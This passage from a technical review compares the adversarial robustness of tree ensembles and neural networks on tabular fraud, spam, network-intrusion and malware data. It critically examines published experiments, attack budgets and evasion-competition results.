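| Random forest, robust embeddings | 81.0%, 81.0% | 65.8%, 65.8% | 73.4%, 66.7% |
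| LightGBM, ordinary | 81.2%, 53.9% | 74.1%, 49.2% | 83.1%, 69.9% |
| LightGBM, robust embeddings | 79.3%, 78.5% | 68.1%, 67.5% | 79.6%, 72.5% |
| Boosted stumps, robust embeddings | 66.3%, 66.3% | 68.1%, 67.7% | 80.6%, 71.4% |

Whether trees or networks do better depends on the dataset. On the IEEE-CIS payments, the best forest is 8 points more robust than the adversarially trained network and also more accurate on clean data. On the bank applications, the network leads by nearly 3 points, but this lead disappears when the embeddings come from a newer network, the FT-Transformer. With those embeddings, LightGBM reached 71.4% under attack and the stumps 71.5%, slightly above TabNet's 70.4%. On the card payments, TabNet and LightGBM are equally robust, but LightGBM is 7 points more accurate on clean data.

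The stumps are the most interesting models for anyone who wants a small one. On the card-payment data, an ensemble of 100 stumps came within about a point of the network under attack and beat it by 8 points on clean data. On the IEEE-CIS payments, 80 stumps were 6 points less robust than the network and 15 points less robust than the forest. Each embedding belongs to a single column, so a threshold on it divides that column's options into two groups, and a person can still read the split. Kireev and colleagues don't report how many trees the forests have or how many parameters TabNet has, so it's unclear how much smaller the stumps are.

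Adversarial training gave TabNet a good trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness on two of the datasets, but a poor one on the card payments, where it lowered clean accuracy by 10 points and raised accuracy under attack by 2. Expected accuracy falls linearly from the clean figure to the attacked figure as the fraction $q$ of fraudsters who attack increases. The adversarially trained network therefore has higher expected accuracy than the normally trained one when $q$ exceeds about 11% on the IEEE-CIS payments, 17% on the bank applications and 84% on the card payments. Training against large attack budgets was also unstable. With a budget of 100 dollars on the IEEE-CIS data, accuracy under attack peaked at 61.2% after 15 passes through the data and had dropped to 52.1% after 30.

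Several of the robust tree ensembles have the same accuracy with and without an attack, which suggests that they ignore every feature the attacker can change within its budget. The attack wouldn't affect an ordinary forest trained without those features either, but the comparison doesn't include one, so it can't show how much the embeddings help beyond deleting them.

The other weakness is that the methods that train trees directly assumed a different attacker from the one used in the test. Chen and colleagues' method assumes an ℓ∞ budget. Kireev and colleagues also tested Wang and colleagues' certified method for stumps, which assumed an ℓ1 budget and reached only 11.1% under attack on the IEEE-CIS payments. The network was trained against an attacker limited by dollar costs. Its lead of 4 to 9 points over the forests trained with Chen and colleagues' method may therefore come from this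 mismatch rather than from a limit of trees.

### Side-by-side attacks on ordinary models

Two recent studies test attacks on both trees and networks, but neither includes a model trained for robustness. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) tested a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, CatBoost (another boosting library), logistic regression, the language model RoBERTa and TabPFN, a network pretrained for small tables. The datasets were credit approval, forest cover, Titanic passengers, tic-tac-toe and a balance scale.

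The attack has access only to the predicted label. It uses SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each feature, to rank the features by influence. It changes the most influential ones until the label flips, then moves back towards the original input to make the change smaller. It could take at most ten steps of size 0.1.

The attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of inputs for every model on every dataset. If these rates refer to correctly classified inputs, the decision tree's accuracy on forest cover fell from 77.6% to about 2%, and TabPFN's from 80.5% to about 4%. On credit approval, the tree's accuracy fell to about 3% and TabPFN's to about 2%. The attack was too strong for these results to rank the models. If the features run from 0 to 1, ten steps of 0.1 are enough to move a feature across its whole range. Kazoom and colleagues don't report how far the successful inputs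 had moved, which could have shown differences in robustness between the models.

They also quote earlier results by Agarwal and Ratha on credit approval, where a black-box attack succeeded on 32% of inputs for a decision tree and 61% for a deep network. The new attack succeeded on 96% for a decision tree on the same dataset. The two studies used different trees and permitted different changes, so the 32% and 96% aren't strictly comparable, but the tree's apparent advantage in the earlier results may have come from an attack that worked badly on trees, as ZOO did on XGBoost.

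In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) compared XGBoost at its default settings with two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. Tabular foundation models are large pretrained networks that predict a new row's label from labelled rows given as input, without further training. The experiments used a fixed budget and a control for random noise. Each model received 2,000 labelled rows of network traffic, and all three had very high clean accuracy.

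The attacker could see the models' probabilities but not their gradients. For each model, Nassiri and colleagues trained a small network to imitate those probabilities, ran 50 steps of PGD on the imitation and tested the resulting inputs on the original model. The imitations agreed with the originals on 98% to 99% of clean inputs. The ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations, and the attacker could change every column without following any consistency rules. Only correctly classified rows counted. The control added random noise of the same maximum size.

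On the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, the attack flipped more predictions than noise did, by up to 38 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5 and 39 for XGBoost. On the other dataset, N-BaIoT, the largest gaps were 54 points for TabPFN-2.5 (at a budget of 0.30), 52 for XGBoost (at 0.10) and 51 for TabICL (at 0.50). At a budget of 0.05, TabICL's gap was only 0.1 points.

At a budget of 0.50 on CIC-IDS2017, the attack fooled TabICL only 0.6 percentage points more often than the noise control did. A very fragile model can show such a small gap if noise alone flips nearly as many predictions as the attack, so the gaps don't rank the models by robustness. At the same budget on N-BaIoT, XGBoost kept 74% of its correct predictions under noise and 35% under attack. The 35% is an upper estimate because the attack didn't use the trees' structure.

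### The missing comparison

No published study appears to train a tree ensemble and a neural network adversarially on the same tabular data, against the same attacker and budget, and report the size of both. Kireev and colleagues come closest, but their best trees depend on embeddings from a neural network. Rajhans and Khawarev adversarially trained both a network and XGBoost on phishing data, but they used one-step gradient attacks of 0.05 standard deviations for the network and Square Attack at 0.3 for XGBoost.

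The existing results therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its training. They also can't show how many trees it takes to match a robust network or how much a wider network would gain. None of these studies trained a single-tree model for robustness, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a readable tree can compete with a robust network on this kind of data.

Much of what such an experiment would need already exists. Kireev and colleagues write that no algorithm can train trees against an attacker limited by cost, but TREANT accepts attack rules with prices and a total budget. TREANT is slow, so it would probably need a sample of the fraud data. The integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues could find the cheapest successful attack against the trees on each input, because a sum of prices is as easy to express as an ℓ1 distance. The network's accuracy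 under attack would still be only an upper estimate, so a lead for the trees would be more conclusive than a lead for the network.

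## Experiments on security data and with realistic attackers

Spammers, intruders and malware writers have a reason to evade a classifier, and some changes are much harder or more expensive for them than others. A spammer can register a new domain name for less than it costs to rent another server. A malware writer can easily remove a digital signature from a program but can't easily add one from Microsoft. A single ε sets the same limit for every feature, regardless of these differences. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the Chen and colleagues of earlier sections) give each feature its own limits and train tree ensembles against attacks within them.

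### Costs instead of one ε

For each feature, the designer judges how hard it is for an attacker to raise the value and how hard it is to lower it, and rates each direction as having a negligible, low, medium or high cost. Money is only part of this, because a change can also break the attack or make it more conspicuous. Each rating has a permitted change, so the attacker can move feature $j$ anywhere in the interval

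$$[\,x_j-l_j,\;\;x_j+h_j\,],$$

where $l_j$ and $h_j$ can differ. When the algorithm tests a threshold $\eta$, only the training points between $\eta-h_j$ and $\eta+l_j$ can cross it.

Unequal limits can remove a conflict that a single ε creates. In the six-point example from the first section, an ε of 0.06 lets the attacker move the points at 0.45 and 0.55 to the same place, so every classifier gets one of them wrong. If raising the feature is expensive and the attacker can add only 0.02, a threshold at 0.48 classifies all six points correctly with or without an attack. (The algorithm tries only midpoints between neighbouring training points, here 0.50, so it would miss this threshold.)

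To score a split, the algorithm goes through the points within reach one at a time and puts each on the side that makes the split worse, given where it has put the earlier ones. This works with any scoring rule, in forests and in boosting. In the earlier example with an added class 1 point at 0.47 and the threshold at 0.51, the four-reply shortcut finds an impurity of 0.405. The algorithm moves the point at 0.45 to the right, leaves 0.47 on the left and moves 0.55 to the left, which gives the true worst case of 0.476.

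The result can depend on the order of the points, so the procedure doesn't always find the worst case. On four general benchmarks, it found a more damaging attack than the shortcut for 88% to almost 100% of the splits, and a less damaging one for up to 9%. With an ordinary ℓ∞ budget, the average $r^*$ for boosted trees was 1.25 times as large as with the shortcut, and for forests it was 1.7 times as large. The largest gain was on engine misfires, for a forest that was 92.3% accurate on data where a constant prediction would reach 90.5%.

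The limits still let the attacker change every feature by the maximum amount at once. TREANT's rules avoid this by counting each change against a total budget. Yizheng Chen and colleagues leave adding such a budget to their method for future work.

### Spam on Twitter

The only security data in their experiments is a set of 422,672 tweets with links, 44% of which lead to spam or other harmful pages. The 25 features describe the account and the chain of redirects behind each link. A spammer can increase most of the redirect features at almost no cost, but decreasing them costs more because a spammer with fewer domains or shorter chains is easier to shut down.

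Yizheng Chen and colleagues trained 19 boosted ensembles with different limits and compared them with an ordinary ensemble and with three ensembles trained by the four-reply method with a single ε. They used the MILP to find the lowest-cost successful attack on each input. The table uses one of their four sets of costs. Moving a feature across its whole range costs 1 if the change is in the negligible-cost category, 2 if it is in the low and 4 if it is in the medium, and high-cost changes are impossible. The rows for cost-aware training give the permitted changes for the four categories in that order.

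| Training | Clean accuracy | False alarms | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| ε = 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| ε = 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| ε = 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Costs: 0.04, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 98.5% | 1.8% | 0.087 |
| Costs: 0.09, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |
| Costs: 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Costs: 0.16, 0.16, 0.08, 0 | 94.5% | 5.9% | 0.109 |

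In the paper's main result, the best cost-aware ensemble for this price list is 10.6 times as expensive to evade as the ordinary one. Cost-aware training clearly helps when false alarms must be rare. The ensemble with limits of 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 is more expensive to evade than the one trained with ε = 0.03, and it would flag about 1,900 of the 71,070 harmless test tweets instead of 3,900.

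However, the ensembles trained with an ε of 0.05 or 0.1 cost more to evade than all 19 cost-aware ensembles under all four price lists. At a clean accuracy of 94.5%, the single-ε ensemble costs 22% more to evade than the cost-aware one, though it raises more false alarms. Larger limits didn't reliably help. Within one group of cost-aware ensembles, the average cost of evasion rose from 0.099 to 0.106, then fell to 0.034 as the limits grew.

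The costs are low in absolute terms, since a budget of 0.106 could let a spammer move one negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range. The ordinary ensemble has 30 trees up to 8 levels deep, while all the robust ones have 150 trees up to 24 levels deep, so part of the gain over ordinary training may come from their larger size. None of these ensembles is small enough for a person to read. The experiment doesn't include a neural network.

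### Intrusion detection with limited control

A network intruder controls the packets it sends but not how the victim's server responds. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used this distinction to compare two tree ensembles with two neural networks, none of them trained for robustness. The study is a single-author preprint with public code and data files.

The data is a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of network connections, or *flows*. Zaro removed duplicates and described each flow by 82 features. The attacker could change 42 of these, such as the size and timing of its own packets, but not server responses, protocol fields or the control flags in packet headers. Altered values had to stay within the range of the training data, and packet counts had to be whole numbers.

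The detectors were a random forest of 100 trees, an XGBoost ensemble of 300 trees, a small convolutional network and a small FT-Transformer. Zaro set each detector's alarm threshold to flag 1% of harmless flows, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The attack budget ε limits the change in each feature's logarithm, measured in standard deviations. An ε of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and an ε of 0.5, which Zaro treats as a stress test, lets the attacker multiply it by about five.

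The table gives the share of attack flows detected. Some figures are ranges because the exact MILP search left a few flows undecided. The neural network figures are the lowest detection rates that any attack produced, so the true worst case could be lower. The last column gives the detection rate for a type of attack absent from training.

| Detector | No change | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | Unseen type |
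|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.8–99.9% | 98.8–99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3–99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

Since the trees' lower bounds exceed the networks' upper estimates, a weak attack on the trees can't explain their lead. The strongest attack on the networks, a search that used only their scores, did more damage than ten-step PGD with full gradient access, which left the convolutional network at 22.0% for ε = 0.5. The search ran on a smaller sample with a more even mix of attack types, which may explain some of the difference, but a better gradient attack might lower the networks' figures further.

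At ε = 0.2, a heuristic search reduced detection to 99.7% for both tree ensembles, which is below the minimum that the exact search is supposed to guarantee. The two searches must have covered different flows, allowed different changes or counted missed flows differently. The gap is at most 0.3 percentage points, so it doesn't affect the comparison with the networks.

Zaro also checked the altered flows for consistency and found that most broke at least one rule, such as the one that links bytes per second to total bytes and duration. When Zaro recalculated the dependent features after every step, the convolutional network still detected only 20.7% of attack flows at ε = 0.5, while the forest detected 99.7%. An altered flow that passes these checks may still be impossible to produce with a real sequence of packets.

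In another experiment, the detectors were trained on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested on the latest 30%. Under attacks with ε up to 0.2, detection fell to 80.3% for the convolutional network but stayed above 98% for both tree ensembles.

Zaro suggests that the trees withstood the attack because many of their splits use the 40 features that the attacker can't change, but did not test this. Training the ensembles without those features would test it directly. If the explanation is right, the result depends on which features the attacker can't change and is little evidence about trees in general.

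### Attacks of an unfamiliar type

To measure detection of unseen attacks, Zaro removed one of six attack types from the training data, retrained every detector and tested it on the missing type. XGBoost was as robust as the forest to small changes but detected only about half as many unseen attacks. A small perturbation leaves a flow close to the attack it came from, while a new type of attack can have quite different features.

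All four detectors recognised distributed denial-of-service floods without having trained on them, probably because the training data included ordinary denial-of-service attacks. When the training data included the distributed floods but not the ordinary attacks, the forest detected 98.8% of the ordinary attack flows, XGBoost 97.9% and the networks about 4%. For port scans, where an intruder looks for open services, the forest's result depended heavily on the random seed. It detected more than 80% of the scans with two seeds and about a quarter with the other three.

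A second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, tested with three seeds and without the transformer, gave similar results. For ε up to 0.2, the forest detected 99.8% of altered attacks, XGBoost 99.1% and the convolutional network 96.3%. Their average detection rates on unseen attack types were 83.3%, 71.0% and 28.5%, respectively. A model can therefore have high robust accuracy on known attacks but detect new ones very poorly, and Zaro recommends reporting the two separately.

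### A study in which the trees were fragile

Rajhans and Khawarev reached nearly the opposite result about undefended trees. ZOO failed on their phishing model, as an earlier section described. They also ran tests on UNSW-NB15, another set of recorded network traffic. They retrained the trees on inputs altered by Square Attack and the neural network on inputs altered by FGSM.

The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. The trees were tested against Square Attack and the network against FGSM. Most of the averages come from a single run each.

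| Data and model | Clean | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, random forest | 98% | 77% | 72% |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 98% | 37% | 76% |
| Phishing, network | 86% | 61% | about 69–73% |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 96% | 18% | 34% |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 97% | 30% | 37% |
| UNSW-NB15, network | 77% | 69% | – |

On phishing, retraining was very effective for XGBoost but made the forest slightly less robust. On UNSW-NB15, it was not very effective for XGBoost, and both tree ensembles remained fragile. The retrained forest's accuracy there fell from 32% at a budget of 0.167 to 7% at 0.3.

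(The dash marks a result that doesn't add up. Rajhans and Khawarev report that adversarial training raised the network's average by roughly 0.08 to 0.12 on both datasets. On UNSW-NB15, that would put its average accuracy under attack above its clean accuracy.)

On UNSW-NB15, the small network seems far more robust than the trees, although it is less accurate on clean data. The attacks on the network and the trees differ, so the network's robustness figure could be too favourable. A PGD attack with larger steps lowered that figure only to 67%, but a stronger attack might lower it further. The trees' figures are also upper estimates, so the trees are certainly fragile under this threat model.

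### Why the two studies disagree

Attack strength can't explain the difference. Rajhans and Khawarev found weaknesses in their trees with 150 random queries for each input and budget, while Zaro found almost none with an exact solver, the stronger method. However, the researchers assumed attackers with very different capabilities.

Rajhans and Khawarev's attacker could change every feature independently, including features that depend on one another. On UNSW-NB15, it could change the numeric code for a protocol by a fraction. Zaro's attacker could not change 40 of the 82 features and had to keep counts as whole numbers. If a tree has a threshold at 3.5 packets, an attacker limited to whole numbers must send a fourth packet to cross it, but fractional counts would let an attacker stop at 3.6.

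The scaling also matters. Rajhans and Khawarev measure changes in units of the standard deviation of each feature's original values, which a few extreme flows can inflate. If most connections last about one second but some last several minutes, the standard deviation could be 30 seconds. A budget of 0.3 would then allow a change of nine seconds, enough to make a typical connection ten times as long. Taking logarithms first, as Zaro does, makes the permitted change roughly proportional to the feature's value.

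Standardising has the opposite effect on yes-or-no features. Their two values are always at least two standard deviations apart, so an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't cross a threshold halfway between them. The phishing attack must therefore have exploited features with more than two values or thresholds very close to the data. Retraining on altered inputs could move such thresholds, which might be why it helped XGBoost so much on this dataset.

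Zaro counts only attacks that hide malicious traffic, while Rajhans and Khawarev also let the attacker alter harmless inputs. The phishing results show this, because half of the addresses are harmless and accuracy could hardly fall to 37% if the attacker changed only the malicious half. Zaro's low alarm threshold also makes evasion harder. When a detector separates the classes almost perfectly, it can flag a flow with a fairly low attack score and still keep false alarms at 1%. Nearly all the trees may then have to classify an attack flow as harmless for it to escape detection.

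No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time on the same models. With the exact solver, one could first let the attacker change every feature that Zaro's detectors use, then remove the rounding, and then raise the alarm threshold. Until then, neither study supports a general ranking of trees and networks.

### Misleading explanations

Security analysts often use SHAP values to decide what to do about an alert, because the ensembles are too large to read. Rajhans and Khawarev found that an attack can change these values without changing the prediction. On the phishing data, ZOO hardly affected XGBoost's accuracy but shifted its SHAP values considerably. An analyst could then look for the wrong cause even when the alert is correct.

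On all four datasets, the forest's explanations were more stable than XGBoost's under ZOO. Under Square Attack, XGBoost's were more stable on one dataset, and the two were nearly tied on another. The stability score measures drift relative to each model's own maximum, so we can't use it to compare how much the models' explanations change in absolute terms. A single small tree needs no separate explanation, but a small change to an input can still send that input down a different path to the same label.

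### Malware detectors under random damage

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) tested a tree ensemble and a neural network on Windows programs. The ensemble, built with LightGBM, has 100 trees and uses 2,381 features of a program's structure. The network, MalConv, reads the program's raw bytes. The table shows accuracy when random noise damaged 40% of the feature groups or bytes. The smoothed versions were trained on damaged inputs and used a form of randomised smoothing.

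| Detector | Clean | 40% damaged | Smoothed, 40% damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 99.8% | 90.3% | 99.3% |
| MalConv | 98.7% | 65.5% | 94.8% |

The trees look much more robust, but the two models made different kinds of errors. On the damaged inputs, LightGBM missed 13% of the malware, while MalConv missed none but flagged most harmless programs as malware, so the network's loss of accuracy wouldn't help a malware writer. Damaging a group of calculated features also isn't equivalent to damaging the same share of bytes, and no attacker chose the changes in either case.

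Giri and colleagues also used a program that rewrites malware without changing what it does. The ordinary LightGBM model still detected 99.8% of the rewritten samples and lost accuracy only when the researchers also added noise. They didn't report the same test for MalConv.

Their certificates are doubtful because the formula for the certified radius requires Gaussian noise on every feature, but their method adds noise to only a tenth of the remaining features and sets others to zero. Many of the noisy copies therefore contain the exact original value of a given feature, so a tiny change to that feature could affect the predictions for many copies at once.

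### Contests with human attackers

The best public evidence about human attackers comes from the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, in which contestants changed real malware to escape detection while keeping it working. According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), about 60 people registered. One of the three target detectors was a LightGBM ensemble that every contestant could inspect. Only the creators of the other two knew how those detectors worked.

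The winning attackers bypassed all three detectors, and five people bypassed at least one. The winners had also submitted one of the targets, so they had inside knowledge of it. Only two teams had submitted a valid detector. The better of these, described in *Against All Odds* (2020), combined several kinds of classifier with a defence that tracked earlier queries, so we can't credit its success to trees or to networks. It came first, but the top attackers apparently bypassed it too.

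More than 120 contestants registered for the 2021 contest, which received six malware detectors, each with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The detector that allowed the fewest evasions won, according to MRG Effitas (2021), a security testing company that supported the contest. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the best detectors missed less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 altered samples.

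That rate makes the detectors look safer than they were, because it still allows up to about 180 successes and an attacker needs only one. The top contestants each found between 25 and 32 altered samples that evaded every malware detector, but nobody achieved a perfect score, unlike the winners in 2020. Four contestants achieved a perfect score against a separate set of phishing detectors, usually with five to eight queries per success.

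CUJO AI doesn't say which of the 2021 detectors were trees and which were networks, so the results can't be used to compare the two. The 2020 result shows that people could evade one ordinary tree ensemble that they were free to study. None of these contest results comes from a tree ensemble trained on worst-case splits or from a single readable tree, and no test in real use has compared such a model with a robust network.
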